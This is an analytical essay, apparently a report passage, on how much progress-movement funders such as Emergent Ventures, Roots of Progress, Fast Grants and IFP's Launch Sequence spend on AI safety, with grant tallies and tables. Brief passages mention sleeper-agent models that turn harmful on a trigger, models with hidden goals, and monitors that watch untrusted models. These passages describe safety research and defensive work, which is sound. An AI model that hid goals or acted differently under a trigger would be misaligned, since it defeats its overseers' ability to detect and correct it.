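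Inferential Gap is a newsletter that explains China's approach to AI governance and safety to Western readers. Its anonymous author has spent most of a career in China's AI sector. The newsletter leans safety-centred because the author gives the risk of misreading China as a motive and wants to find ways for the two countries to cooperate on shared AI risks, though it would be useful even if AI posed no danger. Kim's work is more clearly safety-centred, since she studies the conditions for such cooperation at MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers.

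A strict count of safety-centred fellows might include only Adler and Kim. A generous count could add Olvera, Ball, Leicht and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur from the 2024 cohort who wants better public discussion of where AI is going. The number is between two and eight, or 2 to 7 percent of all fellows, so safety is not a major subject of the fellowship by either count.

### Does the fellowship deserve the credit?

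The institute says its 74 alumni from the first three years have published over 1,500 essays and have more than 150,000 subscribers. It lists 16 of their topics, from penicillin to the history of the color blue. Three are about AI: how to design it for science, programmers in Beijing, and a phrase that kills AI regulation. The institute also mentions AI safety as a subject alumni have covered for the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

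The institute is most proud of Ball. Six months after his fellowship ended in October 2024, he became a senior adviser on AI at the White House, where he helped write the government's AI Action Plan. The plan is mainly about building data centers and staying ahead of China, though it also recommends research on how to interpret and control AI systems.

Ball says that he had "only barely found" his voice when he started the program and had momentum by the end. There is no reason to doubt him, but he was already publishing a newsletter on AI policy before the program began, and by early 2025 he had positions at two think tanks and a fellowship at an AI policy nonprofit. His appointment also depended on the result of the November 2024 presidential election. The program probably made him a better-known writer a little sooner, but claiming a larger effect would be a stretch.

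The claim about Long is weaker. In 2025 the institute named him and Campbell among fellows who had used their success as writers to do something further, in their case "co-found an AI not-for-profit". But Long's fellowship biography already calls him the co-founder of a new organization that will evaluate AI systems for consciousness, so the fellowship can't have led him to found it. Two weeks after the program ended, he and nine co-authors published a long report arguing that AI companies should start to take the welfare of their systems seriously. A report with ten authors takes much longer than the program's eight weeks, so that wasn't a product of the fellowship either.

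Campbell's part of the story is more plausible. Her biography mentions no such organization, and she spent two months in the same small program as Long before she joined him. They may well have known each other already, as people who work on AI in the San Francisco area often do. If they didn't, the introduction mattered more than the editing.

Adler arrived with the most to say. He left OpenAI in late 2024 and was publishing tests of its models by the following spring. Newspapers would have wanted to hear from a former insider however well or badly he wrote. In October 2025, less than three weeks after the program finished, the New York Times ran his essay urging readers not to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed the mental health problems linked to its chatbot. The timing suggests the program may have helped, because it teaches fellows to pitch to newspapers and write for a general audience.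 Adler now tells hesitant applicants that their "writing and thinking will get so much sharper". He learned about AI safety at OpenAI, but the fellowship may have helped him explain it to people who don't work there.

This is to be expected from a short course for people who are already experts. It can help a safety researcher write more readably, but it is unlikely to turn an economist into a safety researcher. Newman's case fits too. His biography says he was already working on a nonprofit to improve discussion of AI, and he launched the Golden Gate Institute for AI in May 2025, seven months after his cohort finished.

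The institute's evidence that the program works comes almost entirely from the fellows, who liked it. It could learn much more by comparing the careers of the 20 best applicants it rejected with those of the 20 fellows who only just got in. It turns away several hundred people a year, and some of them must have come close, so the two groups would have started out about equally good. A large difference a few years later would be fair evidence that the program works.

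The clearest sign of the program's influence on AI writing may come from outside it. In 2025 the magazine Asterisk, which is more concerned about AI than Crawford's institute is, set out to raise money for its own fellowship for people who write about the future of AI, and said it took the structure from the Roots of Progress program. The institute can claim credit for developing this inexpensive way to train writers without having to prove that it changed anyone's career.

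## What Emergent Ventures funds in AI

From February 2025 to September 2026, Emergent Ventures announced 287 grants, about a quarter of them to people working on or with AI. Tyler Cowen's public descriptions mention AI safety for only one of these grants, to the research group Epoch AI. He made at least two other AI safety grants in 2024, so he doesn't exclude the subject. But he chooses grants more by the person than by the subject, and most of the people he has chosen in AI want to use it for something other than safety.

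### How Cowen picks winners

Cowen explained his method in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018). Applicants submit a proposal of at most 1,500 words. No committee screens the proposals first, because Cowen wants the "crazy" ideas to reach him. He promised to review every application himself, with some help from referees, and to answer most promptly. Winners must usually send him a report of one or two pages about a year later. He wrote that anyone who can't show progress in a short report probably hasn't made any.

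The original form also asked applicants to name a mainstream view they absolutely agreed with. Cowen called this a trick question, meant to reverse the fashion for contrarian opinions. He might learn a lot about the applicant from the answer, though nothing about the project.

In his answers to a questionnaire for economists looking for funding, Cowen says he still makes every decision. He sends many proposals to outside reviewers, whom he chooses for their knowledge of technical fields he doesn't know well. He does not advertise because he fears getting too many applications. Almost every day someone, usually a past winner, recommends a project to him. He gives no feedback to people he turns down. Perhaps the most common mistake he sees is timidity.

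This way of finding applicants probably affects how much AI safety work Cowen sees. Winners recommend people they know, so having many young biologists and economists among the winners brings in more of them. When he rejects a safety researcher, neither the researcher nor anyone else learns whether he disliked the plan or thought the whole subject unpromising.

A past winner, technicalities (2022), wrote in *Emergent Ventures AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, that credentials count for very little and that the application form takes up less than two pages. The post also mentions that a few effective altruists had already won.

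Emergent Ventures has funded some people more than once for quite different projects, which suggests that a project's subject is not its main interest. According to Marginal Revolution's *Results for “emergent cohort”*, which collects older announcements, 16-year-old Aden Nurie won a grant in 2024 to build an app for finding soccer games. In September 2025 he and a partner won another for an AI algorithm that finds comparable properties on the housing market. Scott Ellis of Ontario won in May 2026 for making movies with AI and again in June for biographies of scientists on YouTube.

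Cowen also told applicants that he doesn't mind if they make a profit, and that a quick path to revenue is an advantage. This probably favors AI products over AI safety work, because a student with a tutoring program can find customers within months, while few people will pay for a proof that a future system would let itself be switched off.

Emergent Ventures publishes very little about its grants. Cowen announces each winner in a line or so, usually with a name, a place and a few words about the project, and never gives the amount. One complete entry reads "Richard Ng, London, AI agents." The announcements therefore don't distinguish a grant for a plane ticket from one for a year's salary, and nobody outside the program can say what share of its money has gone to AI.

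### A fund for archaeology but not for AI safety

Donors can pay for special parts of the program, which Cowen and his colleagues call verticals or tranches. Mercatus Center's *New Emergent Ventures Vertical Supports Talent Identification Projects* mentions 2020 verticals for India and Covid research and introduces one for finding talented young scientists. Another Mercatus Center announcement covers Africa and the Caribbean. An early version of the program's home page, Mercatus Center's *Emergent Ventures*, offers Covid grants, Covid prizes and the India program. None of these pages mentions a fund for AI safety. The closest match in the regional programs is a grant to Joshua Walcott, a university lecturer from Trinidad, for research and writing on existential risk and Caribbean geopolitics.

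Emergent Ventures did have a tranche for AI in general. Marginal Revolution's *AI for Emergent Ventures* (2022) announced it in April of that year, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The money was a gift from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The tranche was meant to find and support AI researchers, especially in emerging economies. Cowen argued that credential requirements, slow reviews and ageism put such people off applying for money elsewhere. Someone working on alignment could have applied too, but people who fear that AI is advancing too fast might not welcome a fund that adds more AI researchers.

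The program's archaeology grants show that the lack of a tranche for a subject is weak evidence of how much Cowen himself values it. In January 2026 the 51st cohort included a group of archaeologists sponsored by a donor, Yonatan Ben Shimon. The 55th cohort had another winner from an archaeology tranche, who uses radar on drones to look for buried landscapes, and two more archaeologists won in August. Archaeology received five grants in nine months, during which no winner's description in any field mentioned AI safety. Cowen presumably doesn't think archaeology matters more than the survival of humanity. A donor paid for archaeology grants, and apparently nobody has done the same for AI safety.

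Other websites give conflicting accounts of the program's priorities. The grant-listing site Granted describes AI proposals as "a major funding priority" and gives alignment and governance as examples. This isn't good evidence, because the page cites no statement by Cowen or Mercatus and much of it looks like standard text that has little to do with Emergent Ventures. For example, it quotes success rates for federal grants and advises applicants to prepare a budget justification and a statement of organizational capability.

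An opportunities board for effective altruists lists the program, under the title *Grantee, Emergent Ventures*, in the categories of institutional decision-making and global priorities research. A safety researcher searching the board by cause would probably not find it. If so, the small number of safety grants may partly reflect who applies.

### Twelve winners from August 2025

In the 45th cohort, for example, nine of the 12 entries don't mention AI. They include a travel grant for someone in Limerick, support for the journalist Jerusalem Demsas, and a project described only as "Confessions".

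Jon Cooper, who splits his time between Britain and Stanford, won a grant for work on AI and historical archives. The project clearly uses AI as a research tool, so the grant belongs under AI use or industry.

Jal Patel, a 16-year-old from Regina in Canada, received "general career support for AI and biotech." This grant is also best classified as AI use, though with less confidence. AI and biotech may be separate interests, and Patel could end up working on drug design or on safeguards for the AI models used in it.

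The third is Adria Moret, from Barcelona, who works on AI and philosophy "so LLMs understand animal welfare better" (LLMs are large language models). "Risk-adjacent" seems a better label for this project than "AI safety". There is a real case for calling it safety, because the question of which values an AI system should have is close to the center of alignment research, and if millions of people ask language models about farming, food and law, it matters whether their answers treat the suffering of hens as important. But most developers and users haven't asked for a model that promotes animal welfare, so this isn't alignment in the usual sense, and the project would still help animals if AI posed no danger to anyone.

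On that reading, none of this cohort's AI grants are for safety, but a third are if Moret counts. A single cohort is too small to be strong evidence.

### Twenty cohorts

The table below sorts every cohort from Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 40th cohort* (2025) to the 59th, plus the 33rd and 37th from 2024 for comparison. It leaves out the separate lists for India and for Africa and the Caribbean.

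An entry counts as AI if it mentions AI, machine learning, language models or AI agents. Robots, self-driving cars and attempts to copy a brain onto a computer don't count unless the entry also mentions AI. A fellowship for "agentic" Taiwanese college students doesn't count either, because "agentic" there means that they take initiative. The table lists an entry as AI use if it mentions AI together with another field, such as biology, and as unclear if it mentions only that someone works on AI.

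| Cohort | Date | Entries | Safety-centred | Risk-adjacent | AI use or industry | Unclear | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33rd | April 2024 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 37th | September 2024 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 40th | February 2025 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 41st | March 2025 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 42nd | May 2025 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 43rd | June 2025 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
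| 44th | August 2025 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45th | August 2025 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 46th | September 2025 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 47th | October 2025 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 48th | November 2025 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 49th | November 2025 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50th | December 2025 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 51st | January 2026 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 52nd | February 2026 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
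| 53rd | April 2026 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 54th | May 2026 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 55th | June 2026 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 56th | July 2026 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 57th | August 2026 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 58th | August 2026 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 59th | September 2026 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total, 40th to 59th | | 287 | 1 | 7 | 47 | 15 | 70 |

AI safety is the main subject of about one in 300 entries, and one in 70 AI entries. Even if all 15 unclear grants were also for safety work, safety would make up less than 6 percent of the program's grants.

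Most of the AI grants are for applications. About a fifth of the 47 grants for AI use are in biology or medicine, including one in the 50th cohort for diagnosing endometriosis. Other winners want to find minerals, outline the German regulatory code or measure how well New York's governments perform. One is studying how people use AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Very little of this work would make the most powerful AI systems more capable.

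AI's share of the grants rose from 20 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, although the cohorts vary so much that chance could explain part of the increase. Safety work did not grow with it. The only grant centred on safety dates from March 2025, and risk-adjacent grants went from three to four. Jason Crawford's view of the movement implies that people working on safety will turn up in most cohorts. They turn up in one of the 20 cohorts, or in seven if risk-adjacent work counts.

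The grant record reflects better on Cowen, who said in 2023 that he had funded some alignment work. Neither of the 2024 cohorts in the table contains a safety-centred grant, but the 34th cohort, which came between them, has two. Kaavya Kumar, a 16-year-old in Singapore, and Ivan Zhang in San Francisco both won for "AI safety", with no further description. These grants show that Cowen will fund the subject when he likes the applicant. They are not proof that he later lost interest, because a cohort picked out for its safety grants will have more of them than other cohorts.

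AI safety accounts for about 3 percent of the Roots of Progress Institute's writing fellowship, roughly ten times its share at Emergent Ventures. Part of the gap comes from the quality of the evidence, since the institute provides a short biography of each fellow. A few more sentences about each Emergent Ventures winner might allow several of those now listed as "unclear" to be classified.

### Grants that are hard to sort

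The grant to Epoch AI, in the 41st cohort, is the only one centred on safety, and that classification is open to dispute. Cowen describes it as "AI safety and measurement". Epoch AI mostly studies how fast AI is improving and what drives the improvement. Governments need such measurements to know when a dangerous ability is close, but investors and AI companies find them useful too.

The Arc Prize, in the same cohort, runs competitions based on François Chollet's test of machine reasoning. Cowen describes it as "measuring AI progress", and it is listed as unclear in the table, as are the two grants for AI evaluations elsewhere in the lists. Epoch and the Arc Prize do fairly similar work, but they fall into different categories because Cowen used the word "safety" only in his description of Epoch.

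Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 57th cohort* (2026) lists Emirhan Demir and Çınar Yıldırım, from the Istanbul area, as winners for "protection against AI agents." They might be defending people's bank accounts against criminals who use AI, or keeping automated visitors off shopping websites. AI creates both problems, so the grant is at least risk-adjacent. If the harm they have in mind is serious, the grant belongs under safety, which raises the number of safety grants from one to two. Another winner in that cohort, Nik Verma, is working on a legal framework for AI agents. Such a framework could help prevent disasters, but courts will need one anyway to settle disputes over contracts that agents sign.

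Toby Shevlane's grant, in the 37th cohort, is hard to classify for a different reason. Shevlane, a former AI safety researcher, won it for "AI and prediction of real world events." A system that forecasts well could warn governments about an arms race or a pandemic, but it would be just as useful to a hedge fund, and the project would make sense even if AI were harmless. The table therefore lists it as AI use. But if Cowen backs people rather than projects, Shevlane's background may have mattered more to him than the forecasting did. Cowen's reasons aren't public, so the table sorts grants by their published descriptions.

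Anson Yu, from Waterloo in Canada, won a grant in the 32nd cohort for devices that detect compromised hardware in electrical grids and other critical infrastructure. The grant doesn't belong in a count of AI grants, though it sounds like chip security, which would be related to AI risk. Its description never mentions AI, and the devices protect against sabotage of any kind. Like research on detecting new viruses, they may still reduce the damage AI can do, since they would presumably also detect sabotage by an attacker who used AI.

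Cowen often describes a grant as "general career support", sometimes adding a field. Tara Rezaei of MIT won a grant for "general career support/AI/o1." Here "o1" might mean the OpenAI model or the O-1, an American visa for people of extraordinary ability, which a career grant could also reasonably pay for.

More than half of the recipients of the unclear grants were 18 or younger, or still in high school. One was a 15-year-old from the Atlanta area whose entry reads "agents and general career support." The description may be vague because his plans are still vague. It is too early to know whether he will make AI agents safer, sell them, or work outside AI.

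Two of the grants most relevant to AI safety, both to Clara Collier for Asterisk magazine, don't appear in the AI columns. She won them in February and June 2026, and neither entry describes the magazine's subject matter. Asterisk covers many subjects, but it takes the dangers of AI seriously, and Collier has argued in it against the kind of agnosticism that Cowen recommends. Cowen funded the magazine anyway, which is some evidence that he doesn't require winners to agree with him.

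### What some winners did later

Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, sixteenth cohort* (2021) lists Gavin Leech, who was studying for a doctorate in AI and received general career support. The announcement quotes his interest in personal experimentation to relieve chronic problems, which sounds like medicine. Four years later, he and Dwarkesh Patel published *The Scaling Era*, which includes a chapter on AI safety. The grant may well have helped him become a writer, but it can't have brought him into AI, since he was already studying it.

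Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, 42nd cohort* (2025) lists Abi Olvera as a winner for "writing and thinking about progress". Like the Roots of Progress fellowship a year later, Emergent Ventures was supporting an AI risk researcher for writing about something else. Her case suggests that the lists of winners understate how many of them care about AI safety, although they may describe quite accurately what Cowen was paying for.

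Anton Leicht won a grant for AI policy research in the 46th cohort, in September 2025, and was also a Roots of Progress fellow that year. If his work on the politics of AI proves important, both programs will be able to count him as a success, but each probably deserves only a little of the credit because he had already chosen his subject when they selected him.

Avital Balwit, another past winner, went on to work at Anthropic. Whether that is a success for AI safety depends on one's view of the company, which does a lot of alignment research but also builds some of the most powerful models in the world. Someone who wants AI companies to stop building such models might say that Emergent Ventures had helped to train an opponent.

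### People or causes

The best argument for Cowen's approach is that money makes more difference to unknown people. In 2018 he imagined an 18-year-old prodigy who hopes to fly to Boston to meet a mentor. A foundation that funds AI safety will rarely consider such a person, who has no institution and may not have chosen a field. A few thousand dollars at that age might start a career. Epoch AI was already established and had other supporters when Cowen funded it, so it would very likely have carried on without him. His grant to Epoch, though the most clearly labeled as safety, may therefore have done less for safety than paying for a teenager's trip to San Francisco.

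AI safety is also a young field, and some of its most useful ideas may come from people trained in other disciplines. Adria Moret, for example, has a background in philosophy. A funder who accepts only proposals with "alignment" in the title would miss the economist or biologist who would have become interested in AI safety two years later.

Finding successful winners in hindsight doesn't show that the program contributed to their success. Emergent Atlas' *The full atlas*, an unofficial directory of the program, lists 1,082 winners up to the 53rd cohort. They are mostly young and ambitious, and many have moved to places like San Francisco, where AI is the main topic of conversation. If 2 percent of such people would end up working on AI safety without a grant, about 22 of the winners would do so even if the program had no effect. To show an effect, a defender of the program would therefore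 need to find many more than 22, not just name ten with impressive jobs, or explain how the grant changed what particular people did.

A critic could use the same method to make the opposite case. The lists of winners must also include people who have helped AI companies build stronger models faster, and the critic could blame Cowen for their work. It isn't fair to credit the program with the winners who make AI safer while ignoring those who make it more powerful. Most of the winners who use AI do neither, so both groups are probably small.

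Cowen could reply, correctly, that averages are the wrong measure because one great success can outweigh all the failures. But the same is true of archaeology, aging research and romantic piano music, all of which he has funded. If backing talented people helps every field they might enter, it helps AI safety no more than the rest. The argument is a decent reason to think that Emergent Ventures does some good for AI safety, but not that it gives the subject special treatment.

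Cowen could make his side of the argument much easier to test. He has read the applications and met many of the winners, so he could write down now which of the 2025 and 2026 winners he expects to matter to AI safety, and publish the list in 2031. If his picks had done much better than the other winners in AI, that would be good evidence that he can spot such people early. It wouldn't show that the grants had changed their careers, but the field could use a funder who can recognize the right people at 16.

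Emergent Ventures can back talented people and a cause at the same time. When Ben Shimon paid for archaeology grants, Cowen kept his short form and quick decisions, and the only difference was that the money had to go to archaeologists. A donor who worries about AI could offer Cowen the same arrangement for alignment. He would keep funding odd and talented people, and he would have a reason to look for those who want to make AI safe.

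## Rapid grants and project calls aimed at AI safety

A fast grant is one that a funder decides on in days or weeks after a short application, with little reporting afterwards. Cowen helped develop this method and, with Patrick Collison, made it famous during the Covid pandemic. Nobody seems to have paid Cowen to run a fund for AI safety, but in 2023 OpenAI used the method to offer $10 million for alignment research, almost certainly more than Emergent Ventures has ever spent on the subject. Since 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) has instead published plans for AI projects and then looked for funders.

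### Fast Grants

Cowen and Collison set up Fast Grants in ten days in April 2020 with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley. The application took scientists under half an hour, and the founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay within a week. They received 4,000 applications in the first week. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000 and totaled about $50 million. George Mason University's *Making Science Fast* puts the number of grants at 200. The donors named in Marginal Revolution's *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021) include Elon Musk, Jack Dorsey and Schmidt Futures, which later paid for the AI tranche at Emergent Ventures.

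Most of the evidence that the grants worked comes from the founders. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), they report a survey in which 64 percent of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 percent thought it had sped them up by a few months. The founders' best example is SalivaDirect, a spit test for Covid developed at Yale. Its inventors could not get money quickly enough from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of over $30 billion. A year and a half after the launch, Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* also concluded that some of the biggest bets had changed how doctors detect, track and treat the disease.

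The survey has the same weakness as the Roots of Progress fellows' praise for their program, and comparing winners with rejected applicants would help here too. If half of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere within a few months, many of the winners probably would have too, and the 64 percent is too high. SalivaDirect is better evidence because its inventors had tried another funder first.

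According to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles donors and nonprofits, several scientists, including infectious disease specialists, questioned whether such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies. This objection has less force for AI safety than it had for Covid, because a bad alignment experiment mostly wastes the researcher's year, while a bad clinical trial uses up patients and may mislead doctors.

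It is harder to say whether AI safety is urgent enough to need rapid grants. Cowen told Research Money that the founders had learned how to fund science better and faster "in times of emergency", and in 2020 the emergency was obvious. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years will see a six-month wait for a grant as a serious loss, but someone who shares Cowen's agnosticism about AI has less reason to hurry.

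Collison told Patel that the founders had also asked recipients about their ordinary research outside the emergency, and 79 percent said they would change it a lot if they could spend their existing grants however they liked. If computer scientists are similar, some might move into alignment without new money, provided their current funders let them.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had answered Cowen by calling for an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, was working at OpenAI by late 2023. That December, his *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) announced a much smaller effort of $10 million in grants, for which he thanked Eric Schmidt. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's word for aligning AI systems far more capable than people.

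OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* explains why RLHF, which depends on human ratings, might not be enough for this: nobody can reliably rate a million lines of complicated code. The program therefore favored three lines of research:

- Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of what a strong system learns from a weaker supervisor. Researchers can already test this by letting a small model grade a larger one's work. The larger model may learn the task properly, or it may learn to copy the small model's mistakes.
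- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. One hope was to build a lie detector for AI.
- Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems.

Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply to OpenAI for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half for living expenses and half for computing and research. OpenAI wanted newcomers and did not require earlier work on alignment. It promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which is slower than 48 hours but fast for a grant of $2 million. Recipients had to email OpenAI a brief update every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

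The program took its name and short form from the progress movement, but none of the movement's institutions helped run it. PulseAugur's *OpenAI's Superalignment project receives $10 million in funding* reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, took the idea from Collison's Fast Grants. PulseAugur is an automated news digest and therefore weak evidence, but the program's name makes the account easy to believe. Aschenbrenner also had a personal connection to the movement, having won an Emergent Ventures grant when he was younger, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness Hedge Fund*.

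Applications closed on February 18, 2024, so the last applicants were due to hear back in mid-March. In May, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after both of its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. If the grants started on time, the people who chose the winners had left before the first quarterly emails were due. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* quotes Leike's statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and notes that OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power in 2023.

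A researcher who already has the money can carry on without the funder. The winners probably lost the advice and office hours that OpenAI had planned, and the chance of a second grant, since OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well. There seems to be no public list of winners, so the program is even harder to judge than Emergent Ventures, where Cowen at least publishes a line about each grant.

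OpenAI kept funding outside safety research. It later started a new safety fellowship and gave £5.6 million (roughly $7 million) to a British government program for alignment. The British contribution may be more than OpenAI spent on the fast grants. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the $10 million for those grants came from Schmidt Futures. The British money is also safer in one respect, because a reorganization at OpenAI can't remove the people who choose the projects.

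### The Cosmos Institute and human autonomy

The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit founded by Brendan McCord, has closer ties to the movement. It modeled its small grants on Emergent Ventures, and McCord was one of the speakers the Roots of Progress Institute chose for its 2026 fellows. Cosmos also has connections in the AI industry. In 2026 it helped organize a lecture at Oxford by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The lecture is reprinted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 458*.

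The grants are for work on AI and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to think and choose for themselves. An example might be a tutoring program that has students write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's. If everyone used such tools, people might remain better at noticing when an AI system is wrong, and they would be less likely to hand over decisions they can't take back. This work is relevant to AI safety because loss of human control is one of the dangers the field covers.

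But the tutoring program would be just as useful if AI could never do serious harm, and it would do nothing to stop a misaligned system that could act without anyone's permission. Such work is therefore best classed as risk-adjacent. The institute's grants are usually a few thousand dollars, enough to build a prototype but far too little for experiments on large models.

### The Launch Sequence

IFP began its project in August 2025 by asking what America needs to build for advanced AI that nobody will otherwise build fast enough. It invited experts to write 16 proposals and added a seventeenth in May 2026. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) lists ten under faster science and seven (41 percent) under security.

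But security is a broader subject than AI safety, so the table sorts the proposals by whether each would still serve a purpose if AI posed no danger.

| IFP's heading | Proposals | Safety-centred | Risk-adjacent | AI use or industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster science | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Security | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The safety-centred proposal, "Preventing AI Sleeper Agents", would have the Defense Department lead teams that attack and defend American models to find sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until some signal makes them turn harmful.

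Five security proposals are harder to place. "The Great Refactor" would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source code so that hackers can't exploit certain memory errors, and "Operation Patchlight" would help defenders find security holes before attackers do. A third would sequence the genetic material in samples to spot new diseases. Hackers and viruses existed before AI, so these three projects would be worthwhile anyway, but IFP wants them now because AI will help attackers. Of the other two, one would protect AI models from foreign spies and one would build chips that can prove how people are using them. Somebody who counts all defense against misuse as AI safety would put all five in the first column.

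"Mapping the Brain for Alignment" comes closest to safety among the proposals in the science list. It would chart the wiring of a mammal's brain, partly to make AI more robust, though neuroscientists would want the map in any case. Between one and seven of the 17 proposals are about AI safety, depending on how many of these six are counted. Even one in 17 is a much higher share than Emergent Ventures' one in 287.

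IFP's reasoning is also closer to Michael Nielsen's than to Cowen's. It writes that misaligned AI could well do harm in the near future and that no law of economics makes defenses improve as quickly as attacks. It agrees with many critics of AI safety that licensing for large models would be brittle, and it complains that safety researchers have paid too little attention to what happens once dangerous abilities are cheap and widespread. The security proposals also supply the analysis of particular fields that Jason Crawford had found missing, since each identifies a technology and who should build it.

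People who worry about AI noticed the proposals. In *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, alejoacelas (2025) pointed effective altruists to familiar names among the authors, such as Miles Brundage, who used to lead a safety policy team at OpenAI.

### Which proposals found money

IFP sent the collection as a bound book to all 535 offices in Congress. In a January 2026 call for new ideas from the public, it listed several successes. The largest came from IFP co-founder Caleb Watney, who had proposed a new way to fund laboratories that use AI on a large scale. IFP says this inspired a billion-dollar program at the National Science Foundation. Philanthropists also announced a fund to buy drug companies' old technical documents, which could be used to train AI models in biology. The proposal added in May, for a project on delivering medicines to the right cells,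 already had its first funding. According to IFP (2026), this came from a program at the Astera Institute, where Nielsen works, with support from Anthropic and others.

Among the security proposals, IFP reported new grants only for "The Great Refactor". Herbie Bradley, who wrote it, received money from IFP and other funders to explore setting up a nonprofit. Work on the proposals for disease detection and for protecting models from spies continued at their writers' existing employers. IFP did not mention the sleeper agents proposal in its report.

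So far the Launch Sequence has done more for science than for safety, and it has helped raise far more money for science. This does not show that IFP cares less about security. A member of Congress can support faster cures with little explanation, and the Defense Department already has its own ways of deciding which research to fund.

The new call covers safety somewhat more. It lists 12 examples of security projects and ten of science projects, and two of the security examples are about alignment and control. One is an AI investigator that would look for hidden goals in another model. The other is an AI monitor that would watch an untrusted model while it works, along with a way to check whether the monitor itself can be trusted. The first results have again favored science. Besides the medicine project, IFP's *Emerging Technology* lists a November 2026 paper on the brain's cell types, which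 is similar to one of the call's science examples.

Like a fast grant, the call starts with a short pitch, of 200 to 400 words, but the later steps are slower. IFP spends 8 to 14 weeks helping the author turn an accepted pitch into a plan, pays $10,000 when it publishes the plan, and introduces the author to larger funders. It also pays $1,000 to people who have a good idea but don't want to write it up. The call suits someone who has a specific idea of what should be built but has never applied for foundation funding, more than a student who only wants to spend a summer trying an experiment.

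IFP, a think tank, may do more for AI safety by advising governments than by finding donors. In May 2026 it estimated that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, needs at least $84 million a year, up from about $15 million. If Congress provided that much, the annual increase would be almost seven times the budget of OpenAI's fast grants. IFP (2026) reported that it helped organize a letter the next month asking Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

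### Funders that specialize in safety

All of these sums are small next to what specialized funders now spend. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, or about $11 million a day, which is more than OpenAI's whole program had offered. Epoch AI, which received the only safety grant among Emergent Ventures' recent cohorts, is getting $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years.

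Coefficient Giving now also makes grants quickly. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, which is close to Cowen's method. The foundation took 12 days from its first conversation with founder Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute that aims to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new alignment laboratory waited six weeks for its grant, the largest the foundation has made for AI safety.

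Coefficient Giving, a foundation that treats AI safety as a main cause, attributes the change to its belief that very powerful AI may arrive soon. It does not credit Fast Grants, though its staff surely knew of the example. In 2026 it hired Watney, one of the movement's best-known institution builders, to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

The British government's Alignment Project works more slowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff read them all, picked 101 for a second stage, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60. The program has £27 million in total, including the money from OpenAI, so the first 60 awards average at most £450,000.

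It is only loosely connected to the progress movement. One of its many partners is Renaissance Philanthropy, whose chief executive, Tom Kalil, advises IFP on the Launch Sequence. Other partners include Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, Anthropic, and research agencies from Britain and Canada.

Some safety funders fall in between. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Both figures match OpenAI's. The first form took less than an hour, and applicants could expect a decision within eight weeks. By 2026, researchers could therefore apply for fast AI safety funding outside the progress movement.

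### What speed is good for

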